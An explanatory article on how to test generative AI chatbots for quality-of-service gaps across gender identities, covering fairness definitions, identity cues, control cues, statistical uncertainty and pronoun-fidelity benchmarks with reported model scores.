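# Quality-of-service differences in generative AI across gender identities: how to test for them and what counts as a meaningful gap

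## What it means for a system to serve some users less well

Generative AI systems produce text, images or code in response to a request, and most people encounter them as chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot can serve one group of users less well than others, for example by making more mistakes, refusing more requests or using the wrong pronouns. Researchers call this a quality-of-service difference. Concern about such differences for transgender and non-binary people is older than chatbots. The differences are hard to measure because a chatbot usually has no record of a user's gender and may answer the same question differently each time.

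### Quality of service, allocation and stereotyping

Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) maintain Fairlearn, an open-source project that publishes software for checking AI systems for unfairness. In *Fairlearn*, they define a quality-of-service harm as one that occurs when a system works less well for one group of people than for another. Their example is an image-recognition system that makes more errors on pictures of darker-skinned women than on pictures of lighter-skinned men. They contrast this with allocation harm, which arises when a system helps to hand out opportunities or resources. A hospital system causes allocation harm if it picks fewer Black patients than equally ill white patients for a special care programme.

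Chatbots can cause both quality-of-service harm and allocation harm. Suppose two people ask for help with a spreadsheet formula, and the one who has mentioned using they/them pronouns gets a formula that does not work. That person received worse service, though they did not lose a job or a loan. It would be allocation harm if a landlord asked a chatbot to shortlist twenty rental applications and it ranked the applicants who mention being transgender lower. Stereotyping differs from both. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, gives the example of a chatbot that answers the same question by advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The two answers could be equally accurate and well written, so a quality score alone would miss the stereotyping.

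These categories of harm overlap. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* counts information among the things a system can withhold, so a chatbot that refuses more questions from transgender users both causes allocation harm and gives those users worse service. The same guide adds erasure, where a system behaves as if a group did not exist. A chatbot that "corrects" singular *they* in a user's own biography gives poor editing help and also treats the user's pronouns as a mistake.

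Fairlearn defines unfairness by its effect on people, not by its cause or intent. A tester therefore has to show only that the service was worse for some users, not that the training data were prejudiced. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for its AI products, also has a goal for quality of service. An older page of Fairlearn's documentation, *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, describes a system that works "much better" for one group, and Weerts and colleagues set no threshold, so testers have to choose a number themselves.

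### The user and the person in the text

Most earlier research on algorithmic fairness looked at people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants and defendants. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness to these people third-person fairness, and fairness to the chatbot's user first-person fairness. They argue that first-person fairness needs its own tests, since people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

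A system can serve its users well but describe people badly in the text it writes, or the reverse. A chatbot might call a non-binary politician "he" in a news summary and still give a non-binary user excellent help with a tax return. Wrong pronouns in sentences about invented characters are therefore evidence of how a model writes about people, but only indirect evidence of how well it serves its users.

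In some requests, the user is also the subject of the text. For example, a speaker might give their pronouns as they/them and ask a chatbot for a short biography for a conference programme. If the chatbot writes "she", the speaker has to correct the text, and if nobody catches the error, the whole audience reads it. A cover letter is less likely to misgender the user because "I" has no gender in English, though a phrase like "as a woman in engineering" still could. In a reference letter, the user and the subject are different people. Eloundou and colleagues imagine Lakisha writing a letter for Emily, who is applying for a job at Harvard. A poor draft serves Lakisha badly as the user and may also keep Emily from getting the job.

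### Gender identity, pronouns and being transgender

Gender identity is a person's sense of their gender. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from gender expression, such as hair and clothing, and from sex, which concerns the body. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex recorded at their birth, while a cisgender person's matches it. A non-binary person has a gender identity that is not exclusively man or woman. Misgendering someone means referring to them with pronouns or other gendered words that conflict with the ones they use.

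Pronouns are easy to write into a test, but a pronoun group (the test items or users that share one set of pronouns, such as they/them/their) is a poor stand-in for gender identity. The best recent figures come from *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect*, published in December 2025 by The Trevor Project, a US charity for LGBTQ+ young people. Its 12,174 respondents were transgender or non-binary people aged 13 to 24, recruited through social media advertisements. Of these, 32% used only he or only she, 15% used only they, 26% combined they with he or she, 17% accepted any pronouns, and 10% used something else, often "it" or a neopronoun (a newer pronoun such as xe or ze). They/them test items would therefore exactly match the pronouns of only about one in seven of these young people, and nearly a third use pronouns that would not distinguish them from cisgender users.

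Non-binary people do not all use the same pronouns. The Gender Census (2025), a volunteer-run online survey for people who do not fit solely into "man" or "woman", drew 43,096 usable responses. Three quarters of respondents were happy with "they", 40.6% with "he", 34.1% with "she" and 8.8% with "xe", and they chose 2.2 sets of pronouns on average. The respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. Dev and colleagues add that some people change pronouns with the setting, for instance accepting "she" at work and using "they" elsewhere.

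Sources differ on whether non-binary people count as transgender. Statistics Canada lists them separately, and its 2021 census found 31,555 transgender women, 27,905 transgender men and 41,355 non-binary people aged 15 or over. In the United States, the Williams Institute's *Nonbinary LGBTQ Adults in the United States* (2021) concluded from surveys from 2016 to 2018 that most non-binary LGBTQ adults were not transgender; PBS's *Why a first-of-its-kind count of nonbinary adults is crucial* gives the transgender share as 42.2%. This result depends on the institute's decision to class respondents as cisgender if their recorded sex and current gender matched (female and woman, for example), even when they also identified as non-binary. The institute acknowledges that others count all non-binary people as transgender. Of the 19 non-binary people whom Dev and colleagues surveyed, 63.2% said they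 were trans and 10.5% said they were not; most of the rest were questioning.

A gap between they and he is therefore a finding about pronoun groups. It can't be used to judge how well the system serves a transgender man who uses he, and the model has information about his history only if he mentions it or his text implies it. Testers also often simulate users because transgender and non-binary people are a small share of the population. In Canada, they together made up 0.33% of people aged 15 or over, so a random sample of 10,000 would include about 33 of them, some 14 of whom would be non-binary.

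### What non-binary people said about language technology

The survey by Dev and colleagues is an early source for the concern. Its respondents all knew something about AI, and all but two were white. They tried software that picks out the names of people and organisations in a text, software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and a translation system. For the first two, 84.2% of respondents could see or think of an undesirable outcome for non-binary people, and 89.5% could for translation.

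One respondent entered a passage in which Alice Smith plays for a soccer team and "they" scored the most goals, and the software linked "they" to the team instead of Alice. Others foresaw hiring software that discards an application because it does not recognise a chosen name as a name, or software that fills in "he" or "she" on a lease for a tenant who uses "they". When asked to rate from 1 to 5 how badly translation could harm the way non-binary people are represented, 47.1% of respondents chose 4 and 17.6% chose 5.

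A survey of nineteen people cannot show how common these harms are. Dev and colleagues ran it mainly to test the questionnaire, and they asked what could go wrong, so the answers are a list of plausible harms. They tested for one of these harms in BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave it a sentence containing a possessive pronoun, such as "their appointment", and had it fill in the missing pronoun in the next sentence. BERT picked the right pronoun 86.1% of the time for he, 78.5% for she and 52.1% for they. It never did so for xe or ze, which Dev and colleagues attributed to neither word being in its vocabulary. BERT is far weaker than the chatbots of 2026, and its scores cannot be used to predict theirs.

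### How a request reaches the model

A chat model works from one long text, which the service assembles anew for each reply. The text usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Stored memory (notes from earlier chats), a profile the user has written, and the earlier turns of the conversation may follow, and the new message comes last. Gender can enter at any of these points, and anything that conveys it is called a cue. When Eloundou and colleagues wrote, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and the name was the most common single memory. The model uses the assembled text to compute probabilities for the next word or piece of a word, the service draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same request can yield different answers. Eloundou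 and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the name in memory was Anthony, 95% of answers were about engineering, but when it was Ashley, the answers split almost evenly between the two meanings. The difference disappeared when they changed "5" to "some". A single pair of answers or a single wording therefore shows very little.

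### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

Since answers vary, any measured gap is an estimate. Suppose a tester scores 400 separate answers for each of two groups and finds 80% correct for one and 76% for the other, a gap of 4 percentage points. The standard error, about 2.9 points here, is the typical amount by which that gap would vary if the tester repeated the whole exercise with fresh questions and answers. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate, in this case from −1.7 to 9.7 points. Over many repetitions, intervals built this way contain the true gap 95% of the time. The p-value, about 0.17 here, is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true gap were zero. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not. The two groups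 may still have received unequal service, because the interval includes gaps of more than nine points. With 1,600 answers per group, the same 4-point gap would have an interval from 1.1 to 6.9 points and a p-value of about 0.006.

The Trevor Project reports that respondents had 31% lower odds of a suicide attempt in the past year if many or most people in their lives respected their pronouns, after adjustment for age, race, sexual orientation and gender identity (95% confidence interval 22% to 40% lower, p < 0.001). Chance is a poor explanation for this difference. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show that respect for pronouns caused it, and this one asked about people, so it doesn't measure the effects of a chatbot's mistakes.

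### The four steps of a test

Fairlearn divides an assessment into identifying the harms, identifying the groups, quantifying the harms and comparing them across groups. A chatbot test has to adapt this, because the tester must put the user's gender into the request and must judge the comparison once it is made. With the harm and the groups settled, four steps remain:

1. Tell the model who the user is. In a counterfactual test, the tester sends the same request several times, changes only the cue, and compares the outputs.
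2. Score what comes out, for correct pronouns, for accuracy and usefulness, and for refusals.
3. Compute the gap, meaning the difference in average score between one group and a stated comparison group, together with its uncertainty.
4. Decide whether the gap matters, by setting it against a margin: the smallest gap that would matter in practice, which the tester fixes before seeing the data.

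## How a test tells the model who the user is

Most testers write the requests themselves rather than recruit real users. They add a cue about the user's gender to a request and treat the model's answer as the one such a user would receive. The cue can be a statement of gender, a name, a set of pronouns or an earlier conversation. Real users give some of these cues far more often than others, and a gap that appears with one cue may not appear with another.

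### A statement in the user's message

The most direct cue is a sentence such as "I am non-binary" before the request. It can state any gender identity, including those that names and pronouns cannot show.

Real users seldom write such sentences. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) examined 1.24 million messages that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had sent to ChatGPT and donated for research. They used a language model to flag messages containing personal information and sort them into twenty categories. Gender accounted for 0.27% of the 428,865 messages the model flagged, or roughly one in every thousand messages overall. The donors' records listed them only as male or female, so the rate among non-binary users could be quite different.

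A test that explicitly states the user's gender doesn't cover the many users who never mention theirs. It may also exaggerate the model's usual behaviour. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) suggest in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* that a model can treat an unprompted statement of gender as a sign that the user wants a tailored answer.

### A statement in the system prompt or memory

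A test can also state the user's gender identity in the system prompt, as in "The user is non-binary", to imitate a stored profile or memory. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) puts a line labelled "MEMORY" before each request, with text such as "User is a Black male".

Memory often holds details that users never asked the service to keep. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people, mostly in the United States and Europe. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT had stored names for 63% of the participants. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) covered 7,051 entries from 766 users and classed about a quarter of the entries as socio-demographic details relevant to health.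 These figures don't isolate gender identity, but memory could also store a remark about gender and pass it to the model long after the user made it.

A bare sentence about the user in the system prompt only roughly imitates a real profile. In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues published the text that ChatGPT placed around a user's profile. That text described the profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests" and instructed the model to acknowledge the profile only when a request directly concerned it. A test that omits this text may find larger gaps than real users experience.

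### First names

A name can appear in the message ("My name is Ashley") or in memory. The route seems to matter little: when Eloundou and colleagues supplied names through memory and through a user-written profile, the two sets of stereotyping scores had a correlation of 0.97. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

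Names cannot identify users as non-binary. Weeber and colleagues took names from North Carolina's voter register. For men and women, they chose names that belonged to one gender at least 90% of the time. For non-binary users, they could only choose names that were equally common among men and women. They relabelled this group "unisex", since many men and women have such names and many non-binary people do not. If a model's answers to "Riley" match its answers to "John", that is almost no evidence of how it treats someone it knows to be non-binary. Names cannot identify transgender men and women either, since they may have the same names as cisgender people.

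### Pronouns

A pronoun cue is a statement such as "My pronouns are they/them". It is unclear how often users state their pronouns, because the twenty categories in Zaman and Garimella's count do not list pronouns separately. Conversations rarely reveal a user's pronouns any other way, because people asking for help call themselves "I".

A tester can use pronoun cues to compare service across pronoun groups, including people who use neopronouns. These cues cannot show whether a transgender man who uses "he" or a non-binary person who uses "she" gets worse service than a cisgender person who uses the same pronoun, because the model sees the same cue for both.

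### Earlier conversations

A tester can also place a whole earlier conversation before the new question. Every user who continues a chat supplies this cue, and Weeber and colleagues regard it as the most realistic of the six cues they tested. They took human conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between recruited participants and chatbots, and synthetic ones from a dataset in which language models simulated users with particular attributes.

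Conversations differ in much more than the user's gender. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed real conversations before questions about salaries, health, law and other matters, and found that topic predicted the answers better than demographic group did. When two people from the same group had discussed the same topic, the salaries that Google's Gemma 3 12B recommended to them differed by $1,494 on average, compared with $1,678 when they had discussed different topics. Belonging to different groups added only $3 to $14. Women and non-binary participants also talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, so a gap between the answers they and men receive could come from the topic. Users would still receive different answers, but the model could produce that gap without inferring anyone's gender.

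Models are not very good at guessing a user's gender from one conversation. Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI, was right in 58.6% of cases, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 49.8%. Longer records reveal more. When Zaman and Garimella gave the older Llama 3.3 70B people's entire ChatGPT histories, with explicit statements about themselves removed, it correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women. Writing style also matters, and *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that gender-associated styles changed answers more than the name at the end of a message did.

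### What changes when only the cue changes

Weeber and colleagues compared six cues to the user's identity. Four used a name or a statement, in either the system prompt or the user's message, and the other two used a human or a synthetic conversation. They simulated ten personas, or imaginary users with one attribute each, covering three genders, four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, two each from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

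Each model answered 1,666 questions. Five hundred came from a benchmark by Kearney and colleagues and asked for medical, legal, political, salary or benefits advice. Another 500 were medical claims to judge true or false, and 500 were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The other 166 asked for writing on political issues. Each cue had five versions, and the models answered each prompt three times, for a total of about 10.5 million answers.

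Counting each advice topic separately gives eight tasks. On each task the researchers compared the personas by gender, race and age, which makes 24 comparisons per cue. They found significant differences (p below 0.01) in 1 of the 24 for names in the system prompt, 9 for human conversations and 20 for statements in the user's message. The pattern of differences also varied by cue. Another cue produced exactly the same pattern in only two of the nine comparisons where human conversations produced a difference.

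At least one cue led to different results for non-binary personas than for male or female ones on six of the eight tasks. The table shows the gap between non-binary and male personas on four of these tasks, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models. A minus sign means a lower figure for non-binary personas, and an asterisk marks a significant gap.

| Cue | Agreed with the Reddit verdict | Judged medical claim correctly | Advised seeking medical care | Said user could get benefits |
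|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in user's message | −7.1* | −1.4* | +5.1* | +7.3* |
| Statement in system prompt | −2.8* | −0.6 | +3.0* | +2.7* |
| Human conversation | −1.7* | −0.4 | −0.8 | +2.3* |
| Synthetic conversation | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.9 | −1.2 |
| Unisex name in user's message | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Unisex name in system prompt | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.3 |

Weeber and colleagues write that accuracy can be more than five points lower for non-binary personas than for male personas on both the Reddit posts and the medical claims. Averaged over the models, the gap is that large on the Reddit posts but only 1.4 points on the medical claims, so a gap above five points on the medical claims could apply only to individual models.

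The 7.1-point gap also needs careful interpretation because "accuracy" on the Reddit posts means agreement with the forum's users, who often knew the poster's age and gender from tags such as "23F". The researchers removed these tags before the test, but the users' verdicts may already reflect that information. Each persona had only five human conversations, so the 1.7-point gap may partly reflect what those five people happened to discuss.

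Even so, the gap is largest when the user states their gender in the message, smaller when the system prompt states it, and close to zero for names, which do not convey non-binary identity. A tester who used only names would have reported no gap, and one who used only statements in the message would have reported gaps that may not apply to users who never mention their gender. It is less certain that statements in the message produce a larger gap than statements in the system prompt, because Neumann and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, found more bias when demographic information was in the system prompt.

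Tonneau and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after testing Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts, though they covered only men and women, and only Black and white Americans. They signalled identity through names, statements, earlier conversations and, for race, dialect, and asked questions about health, salaries and law. For each question, they measured how much a cue changed the model's answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes across questions. The correlation was about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled different races, but about 0.66 when different kinds of cue signalled the same race. How they signalled identity therefore affected the answers more than which group they signalled. They report similar results for gender.

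They then compared outcomes for women and men in nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, one cue showed higher outcomes for women while another showed higher outcomes for men, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The differences were small. Across all cues, models and tasks, women's average outcome was between 0.976 and 1.046 times men's. A test with a single cue can therefore get the direction of a small gap wrong, even with many prompts.

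Part of the explanation is that cues bring other text with them. The requests in this experiment averaged 42 words. A name or statement added 6 or 7 words, while an earlier conversation added 140 or 246, depending on the dataset. Cues also differ in how clearly they signal a group. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3% of the prompts that said the user was Black, but for only about 0.2% of those that opened with a Black user's earlier conversation.

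### Baselines and control cues

A sound test needs a no-cue baseline, which is the same request with nothing added. It shows whether a cue raises or lowers the score, whereas a comparison of two groups shows only which one does better. The baseline alone is not enough, because any added text can change an answer. On the Reddit posts, Weeber and colleagues found that every kind of cue reduced accuracy compared with no cue, by up to seven points. A tester who compared "I am non-binary" with no statement would have attributed some of this general effect to gender.

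A control cue deals with this problem. It is a statement of similar length and form that says nothing about gender, such as "I am left-handed". If "I am non-binary" and the control both lower the score by four points, the drop probably comes from adding a personal detail. If "I am non-binary" lowers it by six points and the control by one, the five-point difference needs another explanation. Testers should use more than one control, in case left-handedness has its own effect. Neither Weeber and colleagues nor Tonneau and colleagues included a control cue, although Tonneau and colleagues used regression (a statistical method for estimating the separate effects of several factors) to adjust for features such as length and readability.

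Control cues are especially important for neopronouns. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common word like "he" is normally a single token that appears very often in the training data. "Xem" is rare, so the model may have to process it as several pieces that seldom appear together in that data. The letters can also be ambiguous, since Xe is the chemical symbol for xenon. An unfamiliar word like this can interfere with how the model processes the rest of the prompt, much as a typo might, and so lower the score on a question that has nothing to do with gender.

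To separate the effect of gender from the effect of rare words, the tester also tries a sentence with an equally rare word and no link to gender. Suppose a model answers 84% of questions correctly with no cue, 83% with "My pronouns are he/him", 78% with "My pronouns are xe/xem", and 79% with "My locker codes are vo/vom". Rare words alone appear to account for five points of the six-point drop with xe/xem, which leaves one point that may concern gender. Accuracy drops only one point with he/him, which suggests that mentioning pronouns is not the main problem.

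Whatever the cause, a person who uses xe still gets worse answers after giving their pronouns. The control helps developers decide what to fix. More training examples with neopronouns may help if the problem is rare words, but developers will need a different remedy if the model responds badly to the identity itself.

The tester should also write each cue in several ways, so that the result does not depend on one phrase. Weeber and colleagues used five phrasings, including "I identify as" and "My gender is". If a cue is indirect, the tester should check that it signals the intended group. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), people judged 140 candidate cues for demographic groups and agreed well enough on only 60.

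Finally, the right answer to a test question must not depend on the user's gender. Tonneau and colleagues chose medical questions for which the advice should be the same for everyone, and salary questions that already gave the job, location, education and experience. Otherwise, a test can count good advice as bias. For example, Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea are signs of a heart attack in many women but less often an emergency in men. For transgender users, the right medical answer may also depend on hormone treatment or surgery. A tester who wants to measure general quality of service should test such questions separately.

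### Simulated and recruited users

With simulated users, a tester can send the same request hundreds of times at little cost and change only the cue, so a difference can be attributed to the cue. But the tester decides what a non-binary user would say, and may get it wrong. Language models can make this worse when they write the users' part. Weeber and colleagues cite Venkit and colleagues (2026), who found that personas written by language models contained excessive racial markers and stereotypes. In Weeber and colleagues' own results, human conversations produced significant gaps between non-binary and male personas on Reddit posts and benefits, while synthetic conversations did not.

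Recruited users describe their identity in their own words and can bring their real profiles, memories and conversations. They also use the public chatbot, whereas researchers usually reach a model through the developer's programming interface, which may lack the chatbot's system prompts and filters.

Recruited people differ in many ways besides gender, and small groups are hard to cover. In PRISM, which had 1,500 participants, no non-binary participant was Black or aged 55 or over. Neplenbroek and colleagues add that people hired through data-labelling platforms may not chat as they would in daily life. Targeted recruitment can reach far more transgender and non-binary people, as The Trevor Project's survey did.

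There is little direct evidence on how well simulated users match real ones. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) compared written user profiles with real users of two commercial models, using only thirteen questions. Weeber and colleagues describe the results as promising for simulation.

A test can also combine the two approaches. Recruited users could each send the same set of requests from their own accounts, once with memory on and once with it off. Each person would serve as their own comparison, and the tester would not have to invent a cue. The tester would still need to compare any drop in quality with memory on across groups, since memory could make answers worse for everyone.

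### A complete set of prompts

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot helps users of different gender identities equally well with spreadsheets. The tester asks, "Cells B2 to B40 hold hours worked and C2 to C40 hold hourly pay. Which single formula gives the total pay?" One correct answer is =SUMPRODUCT(B2:B40,C2:C40), regardless of who asks, and the tester can check any other formula by running it.

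The tester sends the request once with no cue and then with each of thirteen sentences in front of it. These are the main comparisons:

| Cue | Compare with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| I am non-binary. | I am left-handed. | Effect of stating a non-binary identity, beyond that of any short personal detail |
| I am non-binary. | I am a man. / I am a woman. | Gap between non-binary users and men or women who state their gender |
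| I am a transgender man. | I am a left-handed man. | Effect of a man saying that he is transgender |
| I am a transgender woman. | I am a left-handed woman. | Effect of a woman saying that she is transgender |
| My pronouns are they/them. | My pronouns are he/him. / My pronouns are she/her. | Gap between pronoun groups |
| My pronouns are xe/xem. | My locker codes are vo/vom. | Effect of a neopronoun, beyond that of other rare words |

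Each sentence needs alternative wordings that work for both the cue and the control. For example, "A bit about me: I'm non-binary" can be matched with "A bit about me: I'm left-handed", and "I use xe/xem pronouns" with "I use vo/vom locker codes". The tester also puts each sentence into a stored profile, written in the third person ("The user is non-binary") and surrounded by the text that the real service places around profiles. Thirteen sentences in three wordings and two positions give 78 prompts, and the request with no cue brings the total to 79.

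The tester can add an earlier conversation about an unrelated subject, such as planning a train journey, and insert each of the same thirteen sentences at the same point, so that the topic stays constant while the cue changes. Names are useful here only for comparing men with women.

One spreadsheet question cannot represent spreadsheet help in general, so the tester repeats the set with many different tasks and collects several answers to each prompt. With 200 tasks and five answers per prompt, the 79 versions produce 79,000 answers to score.

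## Measuring whether models use the right pronouns

A chatbot addresses the user as "you", so few of those spreadsheet answers would contain a third-person pronoun for the user. To measure whether a system uses the right pronouns, testers need requests that make it write about the user in the third person.

### When a chatbot writes about its user

Besides a conference biography, users may ask for a summary of a meeting they attended, a story in which they appear, or a draft reference for their manager to sign. They are less likely to see the profiles a service stores about them. If a service saves the note "The user said she is moving to Leeds" about someone who uses "they", the model can repeat the error in every later chat that includes the note.

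A model can also turn "I" into "he" or "she" when it rewrites a text. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a message from someone who had strayed into a national park while hunting, and asked for a journalistic version. The message didn't indicate the writer's gender, but GPT-4o wrote that a local hunter had "found himself" in a confrontation. Writing software can also flag pronouns that users type. A figure in *Learning from the Outliers* (Ovalle, 2024) shows the writing assistant Grammarly marking "xe" as an error and suggesting "he".

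Most tests use short passages about other people, who are usually invented. They measure pronoun fidelity, which means keeping to the pronouns the text has already given for someone.

### Two ways to measure pronoun fidelity

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, distinguish two methods. Probability-based evaluation compares how likely a model makes each pronoun in a blank. Generation-based evaluation lets the model write and then checks the pronouns it used. Both can start from the same invented item:

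*Sam's pronouns are they/them. Sam teaches chemistry, and last year ___ students won a national prize.*

For the probability method, the tester fills the blank with each of four pronouns to make four complete texts. Multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens yields the probability of the whole text. The product is tiny, so testers work with its logarithm, where a value closer to zero means a more probable text. Suppose the model gives these results:

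| Word in the blank | Log-probability of the text | Share of the four texts' total probability |
|---|---|---|
| their | −52.0 | 57% |
| his | −52.7 | 28% |
| her | −53.4 | 14% |
| xyr | −64.0 | about 0% |

"Their" has the highest value, so the tester marks the item correct. But a model that produced these four texts in proportion to their probabilities would use a wrong pronoun 43% of the time. The method records only which pronoun had the highest value, not by how much.

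For the generation method, the tester cuts the text off just before the blank and lets the model continue. Subramonian and colleagues collected five continuations for each item, since sampling makes them differ. They scored them with a simple rule from Ovalle, Jaggers and colleagues (2023), in *I'm fully who I am*: find the first pronoun in the continuation and check whether it belongs to the right set. Here is how that rule would treat some possible continuations about Sam, next to the verdict of a careful reader:

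| Continuation after "last year" | First-pronoun rule | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| their students won a prize. | Correct | Correct |
| she won a prize. | Misgendering | Misgendering |
| Sam's students won a prize. | No misgendering | No pronoun for Sam |
| Sam's brother left his job. | Misgendering | No pronoun for Sam |
| Sam's students won, and they celebrated. | Correct | No pronoun for Sam |
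| their students won, and she wept. | Correct | Misgendering |
| Sam was the first woman to win. | No misgendering | Depends on whether Sam is a woman |

A third approach is to ask a chatbot which pronoun belongs in the blank and read its reply. This works even if the company does not reveal the model's probabilities. However, the question makes pronouns the whole task, whereas a user who wants a biography mentions the person's pronouns once and moves on.

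### The first tests, in 2023

Ovalle and colleagues built TANGO, a dataset for measuring misgendering, from sentences on the Nonbinary Wiki. It has 2,880 prompts, 480 each for he, she, they and the neopronouns xe, ey and fae. The subject of each prompt is either a first name or a description such as "the cellist in my orchestra". The researchers had three early language models, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, continue the prompts, and ran part of the test on ChatGPT. The models misgendered people least when the prompt used he or she, more when it used they, and most when it used a neopronoun.

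*MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) instead states a person's pronouns and leaves a blank in the next sentence for the model to fill. Average accuracy was 75.9% for he and she, 31.0% for they and 7.6% for neopronouns, as quoted in *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025).

These averages combine very different models. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), chose "they" correctly only 33.4% of the time, while OPT and LLaMA, which are about the same size, scored 94.2% and 92.5%. None of the three exceeded 16.5% on neopronouns. When Hossain and colleagues put two solved examples before each item, GPT-J's score on "they" rose to 50.9%, but OPT's and LLaMA's fell by about 25 points, to 69.2% and 66.1%. Those drops are as large as many of the gaps that such tests try to measure.

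### Passages about more than one person

Real biographies and summaries usually mention other people too. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models still use the right pronoun in such cases. It introduces RUFF, a dataset of more than five million short passages. In one example, the passage introduces an accountant with the pronoun "her", and a distracting sentence may follow about a taxpayer whose pronoun is "their". The model then has to choose the pronoun before "charges for preparing tax returns", which can only refer to the accountant. Two people completed 600 such passages, and each got 99.8% right.

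Gautam and colleagues tested 37 versions of models with up to 70 billion parameters, the largest from Meta's Llama 2 family. Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Even without a distraction, the models did significantly better with *he* than with *she*, and better with *she* than with *they* or *xe*. Whether they did better with *they* or *xe* depended on the model. Among models that write text from left to right, most of the small ones did poorly with *xe*, but those above about seven billion parameters did better with *xe* than with *they*. Merging *they* and *xe* into one "non-binary" group would have hidden this reversal.

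Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied the internal activity of ten open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2 families to find out why distractions lead models to use the wrong pronoun. In one example, a technician uses *they*, a customer mentioned afterwards uses *she*, and the stereotype for technicians is *he*. A model can retrieve the technician's pronoun (*they*), repeat the most recent pronoun (*she*) or fall back on the stereotype (*he*). The researchers copied internal activity from one passage into the model while it processed another and checked whether its choice of pronoun changed. They found evidence of all three routes operating at once. No single route explained the models' behaviour, but a combination of the three predicted between 91% and 99.5% of their choices.

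This helps to explain why a model can pass a test with one person and still fail on a staff page. If the entry just before Sam's is for a colleague who uses he, a model that repeats the latest pronoun will use the wrong one for Sam. Trinley and colleagues left out xe because models rarely store it as a single token, so their explanation covers only he, she and they.

Training models to reason step by step somewhat improves their pronoun use. *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models* (Gautam, 2026) compared six open models with versions trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose by 31% in relative terms across six datasets, three of which tested pronoun fidelity. Part of the gain came from following the instructions better. Llama 3.3 70B, the only original model already trained to follow instructions, got worse on MISGENDERED and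 on RUFF passages with one person. A distracting sentence still lowered the retrained models' scores.

### Chat models from 2025

In July 2025, Tang and colleagues ran MISGENDERED+, an extended version of the MISGENDERED test, on five newer models. The table shows the percentage of blanks that each model filled correctly when given no solved examples. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores among eight neopronouns.

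| Model | he | she | they | xe | Neopronouns, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 96.1 | 95.3 to 98.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2 | 94.1 | 99.1 | 100 | 92.9 to 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 87.3 | 86.4 | 94.2 | 71.5 | 64.9 to 85.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 | 88.8 | 64.4 | 55.7 | 49.1 to 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0 | 15.7 | 24.0 | 46.5 | 1.2 to 70.0 |

The best models had improved greatly since 2023. Tang and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o and Claude 4, 96.1% and 100%, do not support their claim that both models still falter on pronouns such as xe. Of these four pronouns, Claude did worst on he. Alibaba's two Qwen models were clearly worse with neopronouns than with he or she.

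DeepSeek-V3 needs a separate explanation because it failed even on "he". Tang and colleagues suggest that its training included less English. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the model averaged 95.1% on an English multiple-choice task in their paper. When given solved examples, it also scored much higher, reaching 77.9% for "he" and 99.7% for "they". A problem with the form of its answers would be consistent with both results. Whatever the cause, its low scores for neopronouns cannot count as evidence of a gap between pronoun groups.

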